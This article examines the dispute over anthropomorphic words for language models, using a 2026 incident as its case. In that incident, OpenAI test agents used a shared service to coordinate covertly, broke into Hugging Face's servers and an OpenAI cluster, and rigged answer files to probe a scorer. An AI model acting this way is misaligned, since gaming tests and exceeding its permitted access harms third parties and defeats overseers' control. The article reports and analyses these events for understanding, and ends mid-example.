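# Human and biological words for large language models: the dispute over "alive", "hallucinating", "rogue" and "virus"

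## The words in dispute and the incident that revived the dispute

People commonly describe large language models (LLMs), the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, in words normally used for people and living things. They say that a model "hallucinates" when it states a falsehood and "goes rogue" when it gets out of a test environment, and that its copies may "spread like a virus". Such anthropomorphic language attributes human capacities, feelings or motives to something that is not human. The usual alternative is operational description, which states what a system did, who built or ran it and what resulted. Researchers, journalists and editors have long disagreed about which gives readers the more accurate picture. The dispute revived in August 2026, after AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into another company's computers and writers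 had to decide how to describe it.

### Models, instances and agents

An LLM predicts the next piece of text. It converts the words it receives into numbers, multiplies them repeatedly by stored values, and calculates a probability for every piece of text that could follow. It then picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Semafor, in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), described mathematics as a model's true language and English as the form it uses to deal with the outside world.

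The stored values are the model's weights. Developers set them through training, in which the program predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Once training stops, the weights stay the same from one run to the next. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a model in this sense as a single data file containing trillions of numbers.

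The file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. Each run is called an instance, and a thousand instances can use the same weights. An instance receives nothing from the others unless its operator, or a fault in the set-up, provides a place where they can all write. The file is unchanged when an instance ends.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software gives the model a task, carries out any commands in its output, such as running code or opening a web page, and feeds the results back in as new text. Many models also write working notes, which engineers call the chain of thought, before they issue a command. People base much of what they believe about agents' plans or feelings on these notes.

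The first-person manner comes from post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage. A model fresh from that first stage will continue any text in any voice. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers as "I", and adjust the weights further so that answers with high ratings become more likely. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues for human terms partly because models learn from human writing and developers deliberately give them a personality. A sceptic can argue from the same facts that such a model would write "I was thrilled" whether or not anything in it corresponded to being thrilled. The first-person manner alone therefore does little to settle the dispute, though in an agent the text also affects the next action.

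### The Hugging Face incident in operational words

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several of its models. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To measure what the models could do, the company ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

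The agents shared one internal service for fetching software packages, and instances used it to leave one another notes. In the earliest note, left on 12 May during a training run, an agent asked whether any other agent had found a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not learn of its significance. They rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July instances had set up a new message board. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

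Agents exploited flaws in the shared service to reach the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement two days later.

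Dubach told the story this way in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, before the fullest reports came out, and distinguished between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. Dubach accepts the word "autonomous" in one sense, since no person approved each step. People still chose the goal, the test, the tools, the computing power and the permissions.

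It is harder to keep to operational description when explaining what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, however, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and chains of thought. Agents had already found an improper way to produce the flags, but they assumed in their notes that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

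Readers need to know about the mistaken assumption to follow this episode, and the shortest way to state it is that the agents believed something false. Both reports use "believed". A writer could replace the word with "produced text stating that, and acted accordingly", which is longer and arguably means much the same. The two sides disagree in large part about whether the meaning is the same.

### What the published counts count

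Figures for the size of the event range from hundreds to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the ExploitGym runs, across several models | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
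| About 700 | Agents from the board that went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files that agents posted on the board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 17,600 | Single actions by agents that Hugging Face recovered, with no bearing on how many agents there were | Dubach |

One published figure conflicts with these. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives the same total of 70,000 messages but puts "thousands" of agents on the board. The investigators' figure of 1,200 is more trustworthy, since they worked from a copy of the board itself, and Greenblatt (2026) repeated it in a summary the day after the report. However, it covers less than a week. The investigation didn't cover the earlier notes from training, and agents also used some smaller boards, so a total for the whole two months could be higher.

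All the counts of agents are counts of instances, or separate runs of a model. OpenAI attributes the main break-in mostly to runs of one unreleased research model and to a lesser extent to runs of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number 1,200 is right whether readers picture 1,200 individuals or a few programs running 1,200 times, but they will react quite differently to the word "civilization" depending on which they picture.

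### The same event as a history of civilizations

On 29 August, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators released their reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", an essay recounting the incident in "plain English". In his post announcing the essay, which Hurley (2026) reproduces in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Patel wrote that three secret AI civilizations arose in turn over three months, each from the ashes of the last, and that the third took over part of OpenAI. Two leading agents were named Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon. The essay said that agents "felt" time pass and "wanted" things, and it described the shutdown of one generation as a death. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar quoted "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves" as typical of the essay, and asked for something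 closer to an air-crash investigation report.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, replied on 30 August that the essay was "dangerously misleading". Seth did not dispute the events, and agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that OpenAI's testing and containment needed great improvement. Seth objected to the essay's language, including single phrases such as the mention of giddiness, because of what such phrases lead readers to overlook and to believe. The objection fits Seth's wider view in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which ties consciousness to life and doubts that computation can supply it.

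The incident reports make it possible to set Patel's phrases beside the events they describe.

| Patel's wording | What the reports record | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Civilizations" that got "wiped out" | Successive collections of notes in a shared service; engineers erased one of them when they rebuilt the service | A people with members, institutions and a history |
| Agents "giddy with excitement" | Capitals and exclamation marks in the agents' writing, such as "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" in one agent's chain of thought | A feeling behind the punctuation |
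| The death of a generation | Runs came to an end; OpenAI put the research model's weights in quarantine | A permanent end, and a loss to the one who dies |
| Agents that "sacrificed themselves" | Some agents joined experiments that risked failing their own task, and the results went to the rest | Something of value to the agent, which it gave up |

The words differ in how far they go beyond the logs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the logs contain many exclamation marks and some profanity. Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents "expressed great excitement", which is a claim only about the text. There is more evidence for "sacrifice". In its chain of thought, one agent weighed a step that would not benefit its own task against what the "collective" might gain, which is the kind of trade-off the word implies. But no transcript can establish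 that failing the task would have been a loss to the agent.

Patel answered the critics in an addendum, which Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes at length. Patel argued that an alien species that behaved like this would count as a civilization without hesitation, and that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts" of intention, motivation and collaboration. Patel also pointed out that the agents called themselves a "collective", and they used the word "swarm" too. This is the weakest of Patel's points, because a program trained on human text will have learned from many stories about swarms and could produce the label whether or not it fitted. Dubach's rule is to treat such self-reports as leads and look for other evidence, which sometimes exists. When one agent posted a request that the "swarm" hold off while it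 prepared its next step, another wrote in its chain of thought that it should respect the hold and could wait. The message therefore worked as a request, even if the word "swarm" was only borrowed from stories.

Other parties to the event used their own terms for it. OpenAI's (2026) first notice, of 21 July, called it a "security incident during model evaluation", which names no actor. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called it an "AI-driven intrusion", which identifies AI as the driver. By late August, OpenAI's technical report was using "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", a phrase that comes from The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, whose headline uses "rogue". OpenAI's public summary mixes technical and human language in one paragraph, describing the mechanics of the break-in and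 then an agent looking around a server "hoping" to find a finished solution.

So a dryly worded account can still be unclear, because a sentence with no actor can hide the company's part as thoroughly as a sentence about Alexander can. A full operational description has to include what people did. OpenAI's staff lowered the safeguards, connected the agents to a shared service and restarted the tests after an outage they had not fully understood.

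### Words of life, of mind and of conduct

The disputed words fall into three groups, and different evidence bears on each.

Words of life, such as "alive", "die" and "virus", class a system as an organism or as something on the border of life. Whether they fit depends on what biologists require of a living thing and on how the system persists and copies itself. Chains of thought are almost no help in deciding this, because an agent can write about its own death whether or not it was ever alive.

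"Hallucinate", "want", "think", "believe" and "feel" attribute mental states, but some of them can be used in a weaker sense. Calling an agent's assumption about the scorer a belief may mean only that the assumption was stored somewhere in the process and guided what the agent did, which observers can test. "Giddy" is harder to use in this weaker sense because giddiness without feeling is hardly giddiness. "Hallucination" is the usual name for fluent output that is false or unsupported. The term is odd because in people it means a disturbance of perception, and a text-only model perceives nothing in the ordinary sense.

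Words of conduct, such as "rogue", "cheat" and "sacrifice", describe the system in relation to other parties. Cheating requires a rule and, in ordinary speech, some awareness of breaking it. The transcripts are directly relevant to the question of awareness because one agent, in its reasoning, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of a solution. Engineers have a narrower term, "reward hacking", for scoring well on a training or test measure by a route its designers did not intend, with or without awareness. "Misaligned" means only that the behaviour departed from what developers or users intended, whatever the cause. "Rogue" also suggests that the system has thrown off an allegiance.

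"Civilization" draws on all three groups. It suggests members who live and die, who think, and who owe one another something. This may be why it received so much of the criticism.

### Literal claims, dead metaphors and live ones

People who argue over one of these words often have different uses of it in mind. A literal claim uses the word in its ordinary sense and is either true or false. "The agents exchanged messages" is a literal claim, and it is true. "The agents were conscious" would also be a literal claim, though there is no agreed way to check it.

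A dead metaphor is a word that began as a comparison and is now an ordinary name. OpenAI, for example, calls the isolated computers on which it tests agents "sandboxes". "Bug" and "memory" became ordinary names long ago. Such words do no harm, because readers no longer draw conclusions from the original meaning.

Readers still draw inferences from the literal meaning of a live metaphor. To judge one, a writer can list the conclusions a reader is likely to draw and check each of them. For example, a reader told that an agent "died" when its run ended will suppose that the end is permanent, which is wrong of the model, since the same weights can run again. The reader will also suppose that something particular to the individual has gone. That is partly right, because the run's accumulated text no longer guides anything, although OpenAI kept transcripts of many runs. The reader may also suppose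 that the end was bad for the agent, which nobody can confirm or refute from the logs. A reader who sees only the word "died" cannot tell which of these conclusions are true.

A metaphor can be dead for one audience and live for another. "Agent" once meant a person who acts on behalf of someone else. Engineers now use it for a model with tools, but a newspaper reader may still think of a person. "Swarm" is probably at a similar stage. Defining a word explicitly can remove much of its metaphorical meaning. The agents in the July test described a run as "poisoned" if it had already come across the improperly obtained flag for its task. Wijk and colleagues adopted the word and explained it in a sentence, which let them use it without suggesting toxins.

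People who defend the same wording can also mean different things by it. Patel's addendum treats "civilization" as an almost literal classification, the same one that would apply to aliens. The Gizmodo writer who reported the quarrel had used "groupthink" and "altruism" for the same agents, and defends such words as storytelling that implies no consciousness. Hurley found that people with the same employer also disagree. Two philosophers at Google DeepMind took different positions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh had objected to "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" the day before Patel's essay appeared, while Henry Shevlin warned of the dangers of too little anthropomorphism.

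Some researchers and editors want to replace the human and biological words with plain statements of what a system did and who was responsible for it. Others, including Goedecke, think people can predict these systems' behaviour better by treating them as human-like than by describing them mechanically. A third group accepts words such as "believes" and "wants" if the writer states a limited meaning for them.

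## The case for removing human terms

Objections to human words for software are much older than language models. The best known came from inside AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then treated the names as achievements. Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of these names among the common fallacies about AI, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

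A programmer can give a routine any name, and the computer will run it the same way. If a researcher calls a program's main loop (the routine it repeats as it runs) UNDERSTAND, the name is not evidence that the program understands anything, and anyone who treats it as evidence is assuming what they need to show. McDermott wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", in a passage quoted at length in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026). He proposed that the researcher rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

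*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, discusses another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND, and neither label had any content beyond its English spelling. If a machine-made symbol replaces the second label, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073.

The problem is a little different with language models, because observers apply the word "understand" to behaviour they have seen, while engineers don't label any part of the weights UNDERSTAND. The renaming test still works on observers' descriptions, though with mixed results. "Capable" passes, because a model that solves a hard mathematics problem has solved it whatever word describes it. "Giddy" and "suicide", to which Anil Seth and Atoosa Kasirzadeh objected, do badly, because little of the claim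 is left when the word is removed.

### Bender and Inie's categories and substitutes

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, a computing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, have extended McDermott's complaint from program code to ordinary speech. With Peter Zukerman, they sorted the human wording in scientific papers, news articles and company blogs into eight categories, summarised by Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. Writers describe a system as thinking ("believes"), having the products of thought ("skills"), feeling emotions, communicating ("explains") or acting on its own ("helps"). They also give it a human role ("tutor"), refer to it with personal names and pronouns, or use biological terms for what it does ("sees", "consumes").

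Some human terms are easy to miss. Writing that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task, or that a user had to "coax" an answer from it, implies an emotional state. "Ignore" implies that the system could have paid attention.

The table gives eight of the substitutes. The first seven come from Bender and Inie's *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), and the last comes from Glessmer's summary.

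| Usual wording | Substitute | Category |
|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation | Thinker |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription | Thinker |
| goal | success condition | Product of thought |
| the model shows bias | the model reflects bias | Product of thought |
| answer | output | Communication |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT | Agency |
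| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Agency |
| the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights | Biology |

Some substitutes are better than others. "Automatic transcription" is an improvement because it names what the machine produces. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and presents the students as the ones in control. The replacement for "AI agent" is partly a joke about its acronym, and Bender and Inie invite better suggestions. One reader of Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* complained that most of the replacements were wrong or too general to keep the original meaning. "Output" is indeed too general a replacement for "answer", because a program also outputs error messages.

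Bender (2026) also argues for dropping "artificial intelligence" because the term covers programs that play chess, translate and predict how proteins fold, which creates the illusion of one flexible thing where there are many purpose-built ones. This is a fair complaint about a label that covers both chess engines and chatbots, but it applies less to LLMs, since a single set of weights now translates, writes code and does mathematics.

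The arguments for replacing human terms are independent of one another, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) counts 21 separate concerns in the literature. Four claims make up most of the public case: that human words overstate the evidence, shift responsibility from companies to systems, invite a moral standing the systems have not earned, and encourage people to trust the systems too much.

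### Overstating the evidence

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose Stylebook is a standard reference for journalists, posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It added that writers should avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*.

Meir had already announced this rule in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, along with the agency's first entries on AI and a warning against gendered pronouns. According to the AP Stylebook's *AI* entries, the reason is that the systems have no thoughts or feelings but "can respond in ways that give the impression that they do".

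Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further, saying that AIs clearly do think. Referring to a famous mathematical problem that OpenAI's models had solved, he argued that a definition of "think" that excludes such systems is faulty.

Rozenshtein has a point, because the AP's claim is stronger than McDermott's. McDermott held that a label is not evidence, but he left open whether researchers could provide evidence. The AP denies outright that AI feels or understands. There is no agreed test for "feel", so a flat denial is about as hard to support as a flat assertion. Success in mathematics counts towards "understanding" if the word means handling new problems correctly, but it can't settle whether a model has conscious comprehension.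 Freire and colleagues recommend separating observed performance from claims about the capacity behind it, and judging each capacity separately. They coin "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds, but add that some psychological descriptions of AI may still be correct.

Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind raised a different objection. An AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving, and Shevlin argued that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally. The best answer comes from Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology interviewed in James Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026). Bryson regards human metaphors for cars and ships as normal, but wants people to suppress them when the thing described gets too close to being human.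 Nobody takes "stubborn" literally when it describes a ship, but many readers suspect that a chatbot said to "understand" might really do so.

The AP does not fully follow its own rule. Its main AI entry lists "learning" among the tasks that systems accomplish. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition defines AI agents as systems designed to "act autonomously" on someone's behalf and advises writers to explain the specific use. That is reasonable for a word with a technical meaning, but it is advice to explain human terms rather than remove them.

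Withholding a word can also mislead. In January 2026, Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that the evidence did not support the industry's story that its products could act as "agents" in any meaningful sense. A reader who took their advice as a guide to what the systems could do would have been badly prepared for the attack on Hugging Face six months later.

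McDermott thought the researcher was the person most at risk from a flattering label, and there is some evidence about researchers' habits. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human framing in the abstracts of computer science papers. Their method hides the word for the system in a sentence, such as "model", and has a small language model, RoBERTa, calculate how likely various pronouns would be in its place. The score is

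A = log (P_human / P_non-human),

where P_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human that of pronouns such as "it". A score above zero means that the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
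| Over 200,000 computer science preprints, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those among them that mention LLMs | Over 40% | 48% |
| Over 50,000 papers on language processing, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

Human framing became more common within each row. The rows come from different collections, so the gap between 11% and 34% does not show a sudden jump around 2023. An abstract counts if even one sentence uses human framing, so far less than 48% of what researchers write is framed this way. The score does not measure whether the framing was justified.

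Ibrahim and Cheng's larger argument is about the assumptions that come with human terms. Researchers who picture a model as reasoning like a person will tend to have it reason in sentences. Yet one group got better results by feeding a model's internal numbers straight back into it, without turning them into words first. Another found that examples made of random pieces of text could help a model as much as worked-out reasoning did. Such results show that the human picture can lead engineers to overlook good options, but they don't show that engineers should give it up. Ibrahim and Cheng expressly decline to argue against it in general, because it also led to productive methods. Reasoning in sentences also has the advantage that people can read it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on readable chains of thought, and would have had much less evidence from a model that reasoned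 in numbers.

### Responsibility, and the Grok apology

In January 2026 the press was reporting that people had used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls without consent. According to James Ball's reconstruction, Reuters asked xAI for comment and got the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists also saw a post on Grok's X account, signed "Sincerely, Grok". The post expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters included the post in its story as a statement, and other outlets adapted the story. Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologising, CNBC's described it as fixing its safeguards, and The Guardian wrote that xAI "says it is working to improve systems".

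xAI had made no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the program had generated one. Reuters later amended its story. In the meantime, readers across the world had learned that the company admitted a failure and was repairing it, on no authority but the chatbot's text. The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called this way of writing "a gift to tech companies" that would rather not answer for their products.

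This is the advocates' best concrete case, though vocabulary was only part of the problem. The Guardian's line uses no human term for the chatbot. It falsely attributes a statement to a company, in ordinary language. James Ball suggests that journalists saw the official statement they were expecting, in the form they expected. They would have avoided the mistake by asking who produced the text and in response to what. "Asked by a user for a heartfelt apology, Grok generated one" is accurate, and any editor would recognize that it isn't newsworthy.

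Lawyers have made a similar mistake. In a copyright complaint against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage said that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had "confirmed" that its training material included a certain novel. On the usual understanding, a model cannot look up its training data after training. Gemini's detailed quotations from the novel are better evidence than its own statement. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji report that after X briefly suspended Grok's account, Grok generated several conflicting explanations for users, and Musk posted that it "doesn't actually know" the reason. His correction is clear even though it uses the human verb "know".

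Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to legal texts in which AI "makes" a decision, because this wording merges two events. A system produces an output, such as a score, and then a person or institution chooses to act on it. People also chose the data, the objective and the threshold at which the score has consequences. Brookings would reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act, and have statutes use verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank" for the machine. Instead of stating that "AI verifies identity", a law would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the data and the thresholds.

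Precise wording also makes requirements testable. An inspector can check a system against a contract that sets the image conditions and the permitted error rate, but not against one that only requires it to "see an apple". Brookings expects benefits only "at the margin" and notes that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor a system.

Removing human terms is neither necessary nor sufficient to show who is responsible. "The model reflects bias" doesn't name a company, and "data is used in setting model weights" doesn't name whoever collected and used the data. "OpenAI lowered the safeguards, and its agents decided to attack another company" keeps a human verb, "decided", but makes clear who ran the test. The useful part of the AP's guidance is therefore the part that drew less attention. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* reports that the agency also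 told journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

The Review's columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, applies the advice to the Hugging Face attack and recommends Eryk Salvaggio's argument that models do not go rogue. She compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and points out that nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The comparison works well to make the headlines less alarming, but it also explains the agents by likening them to a clever and highly motivated person, which is the habit she warns against.

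### Moral standing

If a system can suffer, people have a reason to treat it well, perhaps even when that requires some sacrifice. Critics worry that loose wording will lead people to accept this obligation without evidence that the system can suffer. In Global Voices' *There is no connection but human* (2026), a critic named Jarovsky argues that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, a document about how the model should act and why, grants AI systems an undue moral status and risks subordinating human values and rights.

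Anthropic has already acted on the possibility that its models are conscious. Its usage policy now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior towards our models", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude*. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that nobody at the company knows whether the models are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects the idea of model welfare.

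The worry applies to fewer words than its holders think. Freire and colleagues separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure, and note that crediting a system with agency does not imply that it has any welfare to protect. "The agent planned its next step" therefore implies no moral obligation to the system, though "giddy" and "died" can. A rule like Anthropic's also does not require anyone to claim that Claude has feelings, since uncertainty about whether it does is enough to motivate the rule.

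Bender and Inie offer no substitutes for words about emotions because they consider it obvious that computers have none. Many people agree, but McDermott's objection to assuming what needs to be shown applies to denials too. Bender and Inie's advice is easier to defend as a rule about evidence. A reporter who has only the text can report it without mentioning a feeling, and a scientist can still ask whether the feeling exists.

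### Over-trust

In people, abilities tend to come together. Someone who writes fluently about medicine has usually studied it, and someone who apologises usually intends to do better. A human word for a program may lead readers to expect other human traits from it, and so to rely on it for things it does badly. Glessmer lists this among the risks that Inie and her co-authors describe, with the example of a reader who infers from a chatbot's good prose that it can also give good health advice.

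In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), who advocate removing human terms, tested descriptions of products on 954 people. Human-sounding descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products overall, though it was plausible that they would.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns the design of chatbots. Brookings reports that realistic voices, named personas and emotional language can cause people to trust a system more. The lawsuits over suicides that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji mention arose from long conversations with chatbots and had little to do with the wording of newspaper articles. Chatbots would still call themselves "I" even if every newspaper replaced "answer" with "output". Jim Everett, a psychologist at the University of Kent who spoke to James Ball, points to a different cause. He says people short of time rely on systems that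 are good enough for many tasks, even when they know about the flaws.

Human wording can also make readers too afraid of AI. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warns journalists that such wording exaggerates the threat from AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, attributes both the panic over rogue minds and the utopian hype to the same broken metaphors. If that is right, the remedy for both is information about performance. How much trust a system deserves depends on how often it is wrong at the task in hand, and readers can't learn that from either "assistant" or "probabilistic automation".

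### One sentence, rewritten

The main objection to the whole programme is that the plain versions leave things out. One sentence about the July incident is enough to test this. In human terms it might read:

> The agents believed that the scorer would check where they had got the flags, so they broke into Hugging Face to find out how it worked.

An operational version could run:

> OpenAI ran its models with weakened safeguards and a shared service that had security flaws. Some runs produced false statements that the scorer would check where each flag came from, as well as commands that broke into Hugging Face's servers.

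The second version is much more informative. It makes OpenAI the subject of the first sentence, includes the safeguards and the faulty service, and makes clear that the evidence about the scorer consists of text the models produced.

The version without human terms drops the word "so", so a reader cannot tell that the false statement led to the break-in. Bender and Inie's term "success condition" does not restore that link. OpenAI's success condition was the flag, but the agents attacked to get information about the scorer, and the normal word for that is "goal". Someone who knows about the mistaken belief can suggest a simple precaution, which is to state in the task how the scorer works, and can predict that fewer agents would then attack it.

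The advocates have a reply. They accept that their versions are longer and count this partly as a benefit, since it makes writers stop and think about what the technology does. As for the missing "so", McDermott would answer that a causal link is a claim like any other, and that a writer should state it and show the evidence. It is possible to do this without a human verb:

> The models' notes included the false statement that the scorer would check the origin of each flag, and the commands that followed were likely to reveal how the scorer worked. With a correct statement in its place, the break-in would probably not have happened.

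This version restores the explanation, and its last sentence is a prediction that OpenAI could test by running the task again. It also gives newspaper readers no reason to imagine that the agent has an inner life. But it uses nearly twice as many words as the original sentence, and a long report would need a similar explanation every time an agent acted on a mistake. Bryson has written about AI for decades and still has to search each draft for places where "AI" appears as a noun. Few reporters on a deadline will do the same, and the rest could define "believed" once, in roughly the words of the last version, and keep using it.

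## The case for keeping human terms because they predict behaviour

Defenders of human terms think a description should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. They argue that people who treat large language models as roughly human predict more of what the models do than people who treat them as text statistics, and that this advantage outweighs the risks of the wording.

In September 2026 Goedecke defended human terms on the practical ground that they help predict behaviour. A year earlier Goedecke had defended them partly on moral grounds, because people should not get used to treating human-like things purely as tools. The newer argument opposes the view of models as "stochastic parrots", a sceptics' phrase for programs that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. On that view, training had conditioned OpenAI's agents to take certain actions, whereas on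 the human-like view the agents decided to work together towards their goals. Both statements fit the facts, but Goedecke thinks the second explains far more of the social behaviour in the attack. Some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice their own chances for the group. Agents worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit but helped the "collective". A hierarchy of planners and executors emerged, and some agents argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who sees the agents as human-like would expect all four behaviours, while someone who sees them as parrots needs a new theory for each.

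Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, described one agent's refusal in an interview with Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*). Agent 49903 had proposed experiments in which an agent would rig the answer file just before submitting its answer, so that the others would learn how the scorer worked. When its turn came to try a more complicated version, it declined, writing that the existing evidence was strong enough and that the step carried a risk of more than 10 per cent. Cotra said that agents would generally accept a loss if the others stood to gain a lot, but not if the gain was small. That description is more useful to a forecaster than "the agents were altruistic" because it specifies when to expect a sacrifice.

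Goedecke does not think such descriptions require a mind. People say that Amazon "wants" something or "is afraid of" a rival even if no individual there has the feeling. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", and it helps an opponent guess the next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. But the chess example only justifies words for goals, which is less than Goedecke needs. Nobody would predict from Stockfish's goals that it will resent losing or make sacrifices for other chess programs. To expect social behaviour from a language model, a forecaster needs some reason to think the model has acquired human social habits.

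Henry Shevlin warns that too little anthropomorphism can also do harm. An engineer who thinks of test agents as ordinary programs may give them a shared service without considering whether they will use it to cooperate. If the engineer instead thinks of them too much as people, the result may be a useless precaution. In security work, the first mistake usually does more harm. That may not hold for a lonely user deciding whether to confide in a chatbot.

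### From human text to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a mechanism that would explain why human terms predict a model's behaviour. It describes a language model as something like an author who can write a vast range of characters, one of which is the assistant that users talk to. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who wrote the paper, credit earlier writers with the idea.

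The mechanism starts with the text-prediction stage of training. In one example story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. A model can therefore predict text better if it works out who is writing it.

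On this account, developers then use post-training to refine one character, the "Assistant", from material the model already has. Marks and colleagues accept that attributing beliefs to the LLM itself may be a mistake. But they see no difficulty in discussing the Assistant's beliefs, just as they see none in discussing David's.

The last step concerns what a model learns from each further example. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. They describe this in words, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, expresses the same idea:

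P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) × P(c) / Σ P(y | x, k) × P(k)

Here x is the request, y is the answer and c is a possible character. P(c) is the character's weight before the example, P(y | x, c) is how likely that character is to give answer y to request x, and the sum runs over every possible character k. Suppose the example is code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

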